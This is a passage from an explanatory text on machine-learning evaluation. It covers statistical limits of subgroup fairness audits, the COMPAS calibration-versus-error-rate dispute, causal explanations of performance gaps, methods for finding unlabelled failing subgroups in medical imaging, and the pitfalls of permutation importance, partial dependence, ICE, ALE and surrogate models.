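With 50 cases, the model's true accuracy for the group could plausibly be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because it is calculated only from people who have the condition. If 10 of the 50 have it and the model finds nine of them, the first row of the table applies.

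Groups shrink quickly when evaluators combine attributes. Suppose an evaluator divides a test set of 10,000 cases by sex (two categories), age (five), ethnicity (five) and hospital (four). That makes 200 groups with an average of 50 cases each, and many will have far fewer because groups are unequal in size. Each additional yes-or-no attribute halves the average.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses "resolution limit" for the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity that evaluators want to measure. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that in a very small group, even the most extreme result may prove nothing. For example, if a lender's model refuses 60 percent of all applicants, it will refuse everyone in a randomly chosen group of five about 8 percent of the time. Refusing all five would therefore not meet the usual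 standard for statistical significance, which requires a result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If the interval for a gap runs from 4 to 20 percentage points, the score is 4, and if the interval includes zero, the score is 0. This stops developers from "correcting" noise, but a score of 0 is not evidence of equal treatment, because a rare group can score 0 even when the gap is real.

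Having many groups creates the opposite danger. If a model works equally well for all 200 groups and an evaluator tests each at the 5 percent level, about ten will appear to differ. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so a group would count as different only if chance would produce its result less than 0.025 percent of the time. Comparing every pair of groups would take 19,900 tests and an even stricter standard. Sutariya and Petersen avoid this by comparing each group only with people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) instead resample the test data many times to bound the gaps in all groups at once. An auditor can use their method to certify that a model performs adequately for some groups and to flag those for which it does not.

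### Gaps that come from the threshold

A gap that survives these tests is probably real, but it may not come from a difference in how well the model tells cases apart. Sutariya and Petersen found that a skin-cancer classifier's accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but its AUC did not. The accuracy gaps seemed to follow the groups' base rates.

Their second case was a chest X-ray model, tested on 1,757 images. For the label "no finding", specificity is the share of patients with an abnormality whom the model does not clear. Specificity differed significantly between racial groups, while AUC again did not. The model ranked patients about equally well within each group, but the single threshold fell at a different point in each group's range of scores. The gap still matters for patients, because the model clears a larger share of the sick people in one group than in another. For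 developers, it suggests looking at the threshold first.

In a face-search system used by British police, differences between groups also depend heavily on the threshold. Officers submit a photograph of an unknown person, and the software searches about 19 million custody images for similar faces. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test using photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. When the right person was in the database and no threshold applied, the software ranked that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The table shows the results when the software returned only faces above a given similarity score. A false match means that it returned someone when the right person was not in the database.

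| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software found the right person in 98 percent of searches for Asian volunteers and 87 percent of those for Black volunteers. An evaluator who tested only false matches at that threshold would have found no disparity.

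The 9.9 percent figure comes from only 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 percent. Counting photographs overstates the size of the test, because several pictures of the same face are not independent cases.

An evaluator also has to ask whom each error can harm. Here a false match can bring suspicion on someone in the database, rather than harm the unknown person in the photograph. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the setting police use, the software returns the true match in over 99 percent of searches where one exists, and that it is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". Police run about 25,000 searches a month, and trained staff have to check every match. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that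 can run at settings with no significant differences between groups.

### Fairness criteria and the COMPAS dispute

Evaluators who compare groups usually have one of three criteria of fairness in mind:

- **Demographic parity** requires the model to flag the same share of each group.
- **Equalized odds** requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in every group.
- **Calibration within groups** requires a score of, say, 30 percent to correspond to a 30 percent rate of the outcome in every group. A weaker version, called sufficiency, requires only that the same score correspond to the same rate in every group, whatever that rate is.

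Two of these ideas conflicted in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the tool's error rates by race in Broward County, Florida, as equalized odds does. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received a higher-risk label about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, instead compared outcomes for defendants with the same label, as calibration does, and replied that they reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

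Both descriptions can be true of the same scores. If p is a group's base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who do reoffend, then counting the people in each cell of the confusion matrix gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

Suppose PPV and sensitivity are both 60 percent in two groups of 1,000 people, and that 500 people reoffend in one group and 300 in the other. In the first group, the tool flags 300 of the 500 who reoffend and 200 of the 500 who do not, a false positive rate of 40 percent. In the second, it flags 180 of the 300 who reoffend and 120 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of 17 percent. When base rates differ, a tool with equal PPV and equal sensitivity must have unequal false positive rates, unless it makes no false alarms or catches nobody who reoffends. In Broward County, the recorded rate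 of reoffending was higher among Black defendants.

More data analysis cannot settle which criterion should take priority, because that depends on whose errors matter most. Sampling noise also complicates judgements of unfairness. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), the COMPAS debate showed that small changes to the data can reverse such a judgement.

### Why the best possible model scores differently across groups

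A model can produce unequal results across groups even when it treats equal cases alike and is as accurate as possible. Suppose every case is either low risk, with a 10 percent chance of the outcome, or high risk, with a 60 percent chance. The model is given each case's risk level and predicts the more likely result, so it flags every high-risk case and no low-risk case. In group A, 80 percent of cases are low risk, compared with 20 percent in group B.

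| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no outcome (correctly left unflagged) | 720 | 180 |
| Low risk, outcome (missed) | 80 | 20 |
| High risk, outcome (correctly flagged) | 120 | 480 |
| High risk, no outcome (false alarm) | 80 | 320 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 66% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 96% |
| Specificity | 90% | 36% |

The model looks much worse for group B on accuracy and specificity, but much worse for group A on sensitivity. These gaps in sensitivity and specificity violate equalized odds. The model also violates demographic parity, because it flags 20 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other. But a score of 10 or 60 percent means the same thing in both groups, and the model never uses group membership.

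The accuracy gap arises because group B has more high-risk cases, which are harder to predict (60 percent right, against 90 percent for low-risk cases). To check this, an evaluator can reweight group B to match group A's mix. Each low-risk person in B gets a weight of 4 and each high-risk person a weight of ¼, so the weighted total of correct decisions is 4 × 180 + ¼ × 480 = 840 out of 1,000. Accuracy is then 84 percent and sensitivity falls to 60 percent, both the same as in group A.

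No rule that uses only the risk level can be more than 66 percent accurate for group B. To equalize accuracy, a developer would have to make the model less accurate for group A or find new information that better separates the high-risk cases. Looking for that information is worthwhile because the 66 percent limit applies only to the features currently available.

### Causal structure and weighted evaluation

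*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows when gaps like these should appear. In the paper's notation, X is the features, Y the true outcome, A the group and R the model's score. The best possible model gives each case the true probability of the outcome given the model's inputs, which is E[Y | X], or E[Y | X, A] if the group is also an input.

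Pfohl and colleagues describe each situation with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The features may cause the outcome, as smoking causes lung cancer, or the outcome may cause the features, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. They connect group membership to the other variables through unmeasured factors, such as living conditions, whose distribution varies between groups, rather than treating membership as a cause in itself.

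| Setting | Direction | What differs between groups | What stays the same | What explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features cause outcome | Mix of features | Outcome rate for given features | Features |
| Outcome shift | Features cause outcome | Outcome rate for given features | Mix of features | Neither features nor outcome alone |
| Label shift | Outcome causes features | How common the outcome is | Features for a given outcome | True outcome |
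| Presentation shift | Outcome causes features | Features for a given outcome | How common the outcome is | Neither features nor outcome alone |

The last column applies to models that do not use group membership. The two-risk-level example is a covariate shift, with risk level as the only feature. Real data may combine two of these shifts. Making the model as good as possible does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the settings, even with more data or more representative data.

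Unless groups differ only by covariate shift, group membership carries information about the outcome that the features lack, and a model that ignores it will usually be miscalibrated for some groups. Under label shift, such a model has equal sensitivity and specificity across groups, but adding group membership as an input to fix its calibration makes them unequal. Choosing whether to include group membership therefore involves the same conflict between calibration and equal error rates as COMPAS.

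To find out what lies behind a gap, Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation, a general form of the reweighting in the example. The evaluator picks a control variable V, which can be the features, the outcome or the score, and calculates for each group a

T_a = (average metric in group a) − (average metric in the whole population, weighted by P(A = a | V))

The weights give the whole population the same mix of V as group a. If the confidence interval for T_a includes zero, the mix of V is enough to explain why the group's result differs from the population's. In the example, a population with group B's mix of risk levels has an accuracy of 66 percent, the same as group B's, so T_B is zero.

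Pfohl and colleagues reweight the population to match the group because reweighting the group to match the population can require very large weights. If group B had only one low-risk person in 1,000, that person would have to count as 800 people to match group A's mix.

They tested the method on simulated data, with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases for each setting. As the theory predicts, adjusting for the features removed the gaps only under covariate shift or when the features almost revealed a person's group. Adjusting for the true outcome removed them only under label shift, and only for models that did not use the group.

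They then used census records from California, divided into six racial and ethnic groups. The first task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, as 20 percent of Hispanic people and 50 percent of white people in the data did. Adding race and ethnicity to the model improved its predictions only slightly, and features such as education, occupation and working hours explained much of the difference in performance between groups. The second task was to predict whether a low-income person had public health insurance. For this task, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and the features generally did not explain the performance gaps. Nobody knows the true causal graph for the real data, so these results rule out some explanations but do not prove any of the others.

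A bad model can also pass a weighted evaluation. Suppose that, in the example with two risk levels, a model never flags anyone. It is right on 90 percent of low-risk cases and 40 percent of high-risk ones, so its accuracy is 80 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B. Reweighting eliminates this gap, even though the model misses every positive case in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting weighted results alongside unweighted ones.

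Closing the gap by reweighting can also hide a real injustice. In group B, 320 of every 1,000 people receive a false alarm, compared with 80 in group A, and the weighted figure describes only a hypothetical group B. If the group's risk is high because its members live in polluted housing or receive poor medical care, adjusting for risk removes that injustice from the results. Adjusting for education and occupation in the income task can do the same, since both may reflect discrimination. How bad a false alarm is depends on what the flag leads to, since an extra health check might be welcome but detention would not be.

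### When the data leave people out

The analysis so far assumes that the test data represent the people the organisation will use the model on. Selection bias breaks this assumption, and its effect depends on what determines who gets into the data. If selection depends only on the features or the group, the best model that uses both still works for everyone. If it depends only on the outcome, that model's probabilities will be wrong, but a given score will still mean the same thing in every group. The worst case is selection that depends on the outcome together with the group or the features.

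Pfohl and colleagues simulate such a case. Their data include 80 percent of the negative cases from each group, but only 50 percent of the positive cases from one group and 25 percent from the other. For people whose true risk is 50 percent, the apparent risk in the selected data is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.40), or 38 percent, in the first group and 0.125/(0.125 + 0.40), or 24 percent, in the second. A model that learns from these data will underestimate risk in both groups, and more so in the second. Held-out data from the same source omit cases in the same proportions, so a calibration check on them will not reveal the error, and someone has to know how the data were selected to find it.

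### Finding groups that nobody labelled

The records needed for a breakdown often do not exist. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States. Race or ethnicity was reported for fewer than 4 percent of the devices, and age groups for fewer than 19 percent. Even good records may omit the factor that makes a model fail, such as the chest drains that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found by inspecting errors.

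Some methods search combinations of recorded attributes for groups with high error rates, such as patients over 60 whose scans came from one type of machine. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists SliceFinder and SliceLine as examples. Such methods can find combinations that nobody thought to test, but not a group whose defining property is missing from the records. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) predict missing attributes, such as age band and image quality, from the image itself and calibrate the predictions on a small labelled set. They examine these attributes one at a time, because combining all of them would leave too few cases in each group.

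Other methods use clustering, which sorts cases into groups by similarity without any labels. Neural networks turn an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and images with similar content tend to get similar lists. Bissoto and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to detect enlarged hearts, using a public collection of 223,228 chest X-rays:

1. They ran each X-ray through CLIP, a separate network trained on ordinary pictures and their captions, and compressed the resulting representation.
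2. They added the heart model's own prediction for that X-ray.
3. An algorithm sorted 22,263 X-rays into 15 groups on the basis of both.
4. They assigned another 22,281 X-rays to the same groups and measured the model's performance in each.

| | Whole test set | 17 recorded groups | 15 discovered groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.47 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
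| Groups with a significant accuracy gap | | 8 | 11 |
| Groups with a significant sensitivity gap | | 6 | 7 |

The recorded groups included sex, age, race, body mass index and the direction of the X-ray beam. Failures look far larger in the discovered groups, partly because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form them and so tended to put X-rays with high scores together. In the group with a sensitivity of 0.98, the model flagged nearly everyone, and specificity was 0.02. Splitting the two-risk-level cases by score would produce an even more extreme sensitivity gap, 0 percent among low-risk cases and 100 percent among high-risk ones, even though that model has no fault. The accuracy of 0.61 does mean that when the model flags an X-ray of this kind, it is wrong about four times in ten.

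The comparison with recorded groups is also uneven because each recorded group came from a single attribute and had at least 711 X-rays, whereas the smallest discovered group had 223. Smaller and more specific groups tend to have more extreme results, so combining recorded attributes would probably have widened the range of results for recorded groups too.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, an earlier version of this work by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, also covered skin lesions. The same method found a group of 738 images, 721 benign and 17 malignant, on which a classifier was only 5 percent accurate. The classifier must have called at least 684 of the benign lesions malignant. Even if the grouping partly reflects the classifier's own predictions, a clinic would want to know about a set of images in which nearly every lesion flagged as malignant is benign.

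### Checking a discovered group

The group with the highest error rate may be the worst only by chance. Suppose a model makes errors at random on 10 percent of cases, and an evaluator divides 10,000 cases into 200 groups of 50. The worst group will typically contain 11 or 12 errors, a rate of 22 or 24 percent, but its error rate on new cases will be about 10 percent. Clustering can mislead in the same way. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, note that a clustering algorithm divides even a uniform population into groups, and that testing those groups on the data that produced them overstates the evidence.

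The basic safeguard is to find groups in one set of cases, fix the rule for assigning new cases to them, and measure performance in another set. Bissoto and colleagues did this and applied a Bonferroni correction, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the significant gaps they found. Splitting the data may leave almost no cases from a rare group in one of the halves. Bi and colleagues describe an alternative, in which researchers create artificial data with no real groups, run the whole procedure on them and see how large the apparent differences become.

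A simpler check is to compare the groups with random ones. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, clustered X-rays by their mix of coarse and fine detail, then formed random groups with the same sizes and the same proportions of sick and healthy patients. The AUC of their classifiers varied more between the clusters than between the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much. The clusters therefore reflected real differences in performance, but random division alone produced at least about half as much variation.

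Researchers can also test the method by planting a fault and seeing whether the method finds it. Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common in patients with enlarged hearts. Without any information about the marks, the method separated the X-rays by whether they had neither mark, one or both. The researchers had made the marks very influential, so this is weaker evidence that the method would find a subtle fault.

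A group that passes these checks may still be hard to describe. Bissoto and colleagues compared their groups with the available records and could describe many of them, such as side views or images with medical devices. Others remained partly or wholly unexplained. Two groups of side-view X-rays had similar records but differed by 6 percentage points in accuracy. *GH-ESD* (2025) warns that a high error rate can come from a badly drawn group, so it proposes a stricter test for a suspected property, in which errors should become steadily more likely as images show the property more strongly.

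Once someone names the property, others can look for it in new cases and try to correct the fault. The researchers noticed that many patients in one of the groups with the lowest accuracy had pacemakers. They retrained the model to do better on that group, without giving it pacemaker labels. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0 to 73.2 percent. However, only 200 test images were labeled for pacemakers, so this gain could be due to chance.

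## What does a global explanation show about how a model uses its inputs?

To learn what a model's outputs depend on, an analyst can vary the inputs, record how the outputs change and summarise the results over a whole population. Finding a group of cases on which the model fails, such as the patients with pacemakers, does not show this dependence. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) names permutation importance, partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects as the most popular techniques for this kind of analysis. Another approach is to fit a simple surrogate model to the outputs.

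The methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to check by hand. It has two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The output is their product, f = x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ. The output always equals the true outcome.

### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model's score gets when one feature stops carrying information. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but it works for any model:

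1. Calculate the model's average error on a set of cases with known outcomes.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j among the cases, and leave the other features and the outcomes as they are.
3. Run the same model on the shuffled cases, without retraining it, and calculate the average error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second, and average the result over several shuffles.

If L is the error measure, y_i the true outcome of case i and x_i^(j) the case after shuffling, then

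importance of j = (1/N) Σ [L(y_i, f(x_i^(j))) − L(y_i, f(x_i))]

In the product model, shuffling x₁ leaves its value in a given case unchanged half the time, and the error stays at zero. Otherwise the output changes sign, and the squared error becomes (1 − (−1))², or 4. The average is 2, so the permutation importance of x₁ is 2, and by symmetry so is that of x₂. Shuffling either feature lowers accuracy from 100 percent to 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

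A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman also introduced in 2001, answers a different question. In the wording of *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), it shows what the model would predict on average if a feature had one particular value "for everyone". The analyst sets feature j to a value v in every case, keeps each case's other features, and averages the outputs:

PD_j(v) = (1/N) Σ f(x_i with feature j set to v)

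Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. The input x₁ has only two values to try, and the table covers every possible case.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Output with x₁ set to −1 | Output with x₁ set to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partial dependence of x₁ is zero at both values, so the plot is a flat line, even though flipping x₁ flips the output in every row. A reader who saw only the plot would conclude that the model ignores x₁, while one who saw only the permutation importance would conclude that the model needs it.

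Both calculations are correct. Raising x₁ increases the output in half the cases and decreases it by the same amount in the other half, so the changes cancel in partial dependence, which describes the average output. Permutation importance describes the loss of accuracy, and errors in opposite directions do not cancel when they are squared. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) calls the first type of measure a main effect, which leaves out a feature's interactions with other features, and the second a total effect, which includes them. A total effect much larger than the main effect is a sign of strong interaction, and in this example the main effect is zero and x₁ affects the output only through interactions.

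In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) show that, for a model that predicts perfectly, with independent features and squared error, a feature's permutation importance is twice the average variance that remains in the output once every other feature is fixed. With x₂ fixed, the output still varies between −1 and +1 with a variance of 1, so the permutation importance is again 2.

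Permutation importance also depends on the outcomes, which partial dependence does not use. Suppose an organisation moves the product model to a setting where the true outcome is a coin toss unrelated to either feature. The average squared error is then 2 both before and after shuffling, so the importance of x₁ drops to zero. The function has not changed, and flipping x₁ still flips every output. A permutation importance of zero can therefore mean that the model does not respond to a feature, or that it responds in a way that does not improve its accuracy.

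### Individual conditional expectation curves

An analyst can avoid the cancellation by not averaging. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the output for one case changes as one feature varies and its other features keep their observed values. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In the product model, the curve rises from −1 to +1 for every case with x₂ = +1 and falls from +1 to −1 for every case with x₂ = −1. Together the curves form an X around the flat average. The plot shows that x₁ matters and that its effect depends on another feature, and colouring the lines by x₂ shows that x₂ is that feature.

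Goldstein and colleagues showed the same thing with 1,000 simulated cases in which the outcome rose with a feature X₂ when a third feature was zero or above, and fell at the same rate otherwise. They fitted a boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees. Its partial dependence plot suggested no meaningful relationship between X₂ and the outcome, but some of the ICE curves rose and others fell.

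A less artificial example comes from the Boston housing data, a set of 506 records for predicting house prices by neighbourhood. The partial dependence on the age of the homes was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight decline. Goldstein and colleagues then shifted the ICE curves to start from the same point, to make differences in shape easier to see. The predicted price rose with age in some neighbourhoods and fell in others, and the resulting differences reached about 14 percent of the full range of prices. Age tended to raise the prediction where homes had more rooms than the median and to lower it where they had fewer.

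*On the global feature importance for interpretable and trustworthy heat demand forecasting* (Zdravković, 2025) reports a conflict between two global measures in a model of hourly heat demand, trained on four winters of data from a district heating substation in Serbia. Heat delivered at the same hour of the previous day had by far the highest "gain", meaning that decisions based on it reduced the model's error the most, but its partial dependence curve was mostly flat. Zdravković attributes the contradiction to averaging, because the ICE curves for individual hours differed widely. Some of the contrast may also arise because gain was calculated on the training set and partial dependence on the test set. Two other measures built into the same kind of model, how often it uses a feature and how many cases those decisions affect, each ranked a different feature first.

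With thousands of cases, ICE curves cover one another, as Britton (2019) points out in *VINE*, and the analyst still has to work out which cases have which shape. Each plot also varies only one feature. But if the curves are parallel, they show that the feature has the same effect in every case examined, which a partial dependence plot alone cannot show.

### When features are correlated

Permutation importance and partial dependence both change the value of one feature in a case and keep the others fixed. If features are related, this can produce cases that could not exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Britton gives the example of a partial dependence plot of height in health records, which requires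 predictions for six-foot-tall children.

In the product model, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are still +1 or −1 equally often but now tend to agree. The table compares ordinary shuffling with conditional shuffling, which swaps values of x₁ only between cases with the same x₂ and so never creates a combination that does not occur. If q is the share of cases in which the features agree, conditional importance is 8q(1 − q).

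| Cases in which x₁ = x₂ | Average output | Partial dependence of x₁ | Importance, ordinary shuffling | Importance, conditional shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | flat at 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.5 | flat at 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.8 | flat at 0 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1 | flat at 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row the features always agree, and the output is +1 for every real case. The partial dependence curve is still zero, and ordinary shuffling still gives an importance of 2, because both methods include combinations of +1 and −1 that never occur. A model that ignored its inputs and always returned +1 would match f on every real case, so no test on real cases could distinguish the two. Its permutation importance would be 0 rather than 2, and that difference comes only from how the models handle inputs that never occur.

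A flexible model's behaviour on such inputs can be almost arbitrary, because no training data constrained it there. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features, with the weights giving their true order of importance. When all the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for a random forest, a neural network and a linear model. When they gave two of the features a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked those two above three others with the same weight for the forest and the network, and often above one with a larger weight. The linear model kept the right order because a linear model of the correct form stays accurate beyond the data, so the misranking came from the combination of correlated features and a flexible model.

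Linear models are not always safe, though. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to the Boston housing data, and it explained about 92 percent of the variance in test cases. Ordinary shuffling made the share of land zoned for large plots the most important feature, with an importance of about 220. Guessing the average price everywhere would give a squared error of only about 84, so the model must have made absurd predictions for the shuffled cases. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the feature's importance dropped to 0.72, and tax rates and access to highways became the most important features. A second way of restricting the shuffling still gave the zoning feature an importance of 54. A random forest fitted to the same data was much less affected.

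### What should importance mean when features overlap?

Restricting the shuffle solves the extrapolation problem but lowers the importance of correlated features, as the last column of the table shows. The formula x₁x₂ responds to x₁ just as strongly in every row, but the conditional importance of x₁ shrinks as x₂ becomes a better predictor of x₁. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional shuffling, or retraining the model after removing or shuffling the feature, but acknowledge that all of these methods reduce the importance of correlated features because the remaining features can compensate. Zhu and Apley consider this reduction as serious a problem as extrapolation. In a weighted sum with two heavily weighted, almost identical features and a third that barely matters, conditional importance can rank the third one first.

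The disagreement is partly about which question to answer. Conditional importance measures whether a feature adds information that the model's other features do not provide, which can help a hospital decide whether to keep paying for a blood test. But it is a poor guide to whether the model responds to that test. Retraining is even further removed from the deployed model, because it measures how well a different model could perform.

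Hooker and Mentch's analysis of bicycle rentals shows how much a feature's rank can depend on the way importance is measured. They trained a random forest to predict hourly rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values without retraining the forest, but quite low when they retrained after each shuffle. One plausible reason is that season, time of day and other weather readings already carry much of the same information. If so, the low rank means that an analyst could do without temperature, but the deployed forest may well be using it.

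### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a curve that avoids most impossible inputs by moving each case only a short distance. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the range of feature j into K intervals that hold about the same number of cases, with boundaries z₀, z₁, …, z_K.
2. For each case in interval k, calculate the output with the feature at the upper boundary and again at the lower boundary, keep the other features unchanged, and take the difference.
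3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains v, and shift the whole curve so that its average over the cases is zero.

If interval k contains n_k cases, the curve before shifting is

ALE_j(v) = Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i [f(z_k, other features of i) − f(z_(k−1), other features of i)]

where the first sum runs over the intervals up to v and the second over the cases in interval k. In a plot of height, the method would move a child of 120 cm only to nearby heights, never to 180 cm.

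Averaging the outputs of real cases at each value of a feature would also avoid impossible inputs, but it would mix that feature's effect with the effects of related features. Taller children tend to be older, so a curve for height would include the effect of age. Taking the difference in output within each case removes the effect of age, because the child's age is the same at both ends of the height interval.

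Apley tested accumulated local effects on a decision tree with 100 end points, fitted to 200 cases in which two features, x₁ and x₂, were almost equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². The method came close to the true effects, a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂. Partial dependence was badly wrong at low values of both features, where it relied on the tree's predictions for combinations absent from the data. Averaging the outputs of nearby cases gave almost the same curve for both features.

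The method is also faster, because it needs two model outputs per case regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence needs one per case for every point on the curve. On census records of 30,162 people, Apley's curves took about 9 seconds each, compared with about 9 minutes for partial dependence. Partial dependence is unreliable when inputs are correlated, but it isn't always wrong, and here the two methods gave nearly identical pictures of how age, education and working hours affected predicted income.

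The method does not support claims about large changes. Each part of the curve comes from different cases, the left end from those with low values and the right end from those with high ones. A curve that rises by 10 from one end to the other therefore does not mean that the output for any given case would rise by 10 if its feature moved that far. A feature with only two values, as in the product model, has no small steps. It can only move from −1 to +1, which can create the combinations the method is meant to avoid.

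Accumulated local effects are still averages, so interactions can cancel in them too, and the heat model's curve for the previous day's demand was as flat under this method as under partial dependence. Apley works through the product x₁x₂ with features that follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. A small increase in x₁ changes the output by x₂ per unit, and among cases with x₁ = z, the average of x₂ is ρz. Adding up these slopes gives

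ALE₁(x₁) = (ρ/2)(x₁² − 1)

(Apley writes ρ(x₁² − 1), which is twice what the definition gives.) When the features are independent, the curve is flat at zero, like partial dependence. When ρ = 0.8, it is a parabola, while partial dependence stays flat. Apley does not claim that either picture is right, and doubts that the effect of x₁ alone means much when it depends so heavily on x₂. Plotting the two features together helps if the analyst already suspects that pair, but a model with 50 features has 1,225 pairs to consider.

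In their later paper, Zhu and Apley turn the small steps into an importance score that includes interactions. They accumulate the steps along many separate paths through the data instead of averaging them first. They report rankings similar to ordinary shuffling's when correlations are mild, and more reliable rankings when correlations are strong. But small steps do not guarantee a good score. Borgonovo and colleagues built two other scores from them and tested both on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature problem. One score's ranking was far from the correct order, and both scores' values depended on how finely the researchers divided the range.

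### Surrogate models

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complex one, like the stand-in T in Fossemò and colleagues' definition of an explanation. The analyst runs the original model f on a large set of cases, records its outputs, and trains something readable, such as a short decision tree, to predict those outputs instead of the true outcomes. The question it answers is which simple rule comes closest to the model's behaviour. Its fidelity is the average agreement on cases held back from training:

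fidelity = (1/N) Σ L(f(x_i), T(x_i))

where L now measures agreement, for instance 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they do not. As *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) stresses, this is accuracy against the model and not against the data.

For the product model, the result depends on the kind of surrogate. The best linear formula, a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, has all three coefficients equal to zero, because neither feature on its own is correlated with the output. It explains none of the variation, and an analyst who read the formula without checking its fidelity would conclude that the model uses neither feature. A decision tree that splits on x₁ and then on x₂ reproduces the model exactly. But the usual algorithms build trees one split at a time, choosing the split that most improves the fit. Neither feature improves the fit until the tree has split on the other, so an algorithm that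 stops when there is no improvement would never find the exact tree.

*On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) recommends always reporting a surrogate's error, since theory offers few guarantees that a simple tree represents the original model. But fidelity, which measures how closely the surrogate matches the model, is an aggregate metric with the same weaknesses as any other. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured it separately by sex or race on four public datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted which of 20,427 law students would pass the bar exam. Fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 13.5 percentage points below average with a surrogate that adds up one curve per feature, and 11.5 points below with a short decision tree. The test data was a tenth of the total and was divided into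 five groups, so the smallest groups may have contained few students. No gap from the average exceeded 1 point on records of reoffending.

Training the trees on equal numbers from each group did not reliably close the gaps. Such a tree may therefore be accurate about how the model treats most students but inaccurate about how it treats a minority, and an analyst could not tell this from the tree alone.

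### What the model uses and what matters in the world

Partial dependence is easy to misread as a causal claim because it describes what would happen if everyone had a certain value. But the analyst changes only the recorded value, not the person it describes. Britton recounts a well-known study of pneumonia in which a model made of readable rules predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors knew this and treated those patients aggressively, so the patients did better in the data. A plot showing that asthma lowers the predicted risk would describe the model correctly, but a hospital that used the model to decide who could wait for treatment might have let people die.

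The example also shows that global explanations can help people find dangerous rules. The researchers recognized this one because they could read it and knew some medicine. A neural network trained on the same data could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

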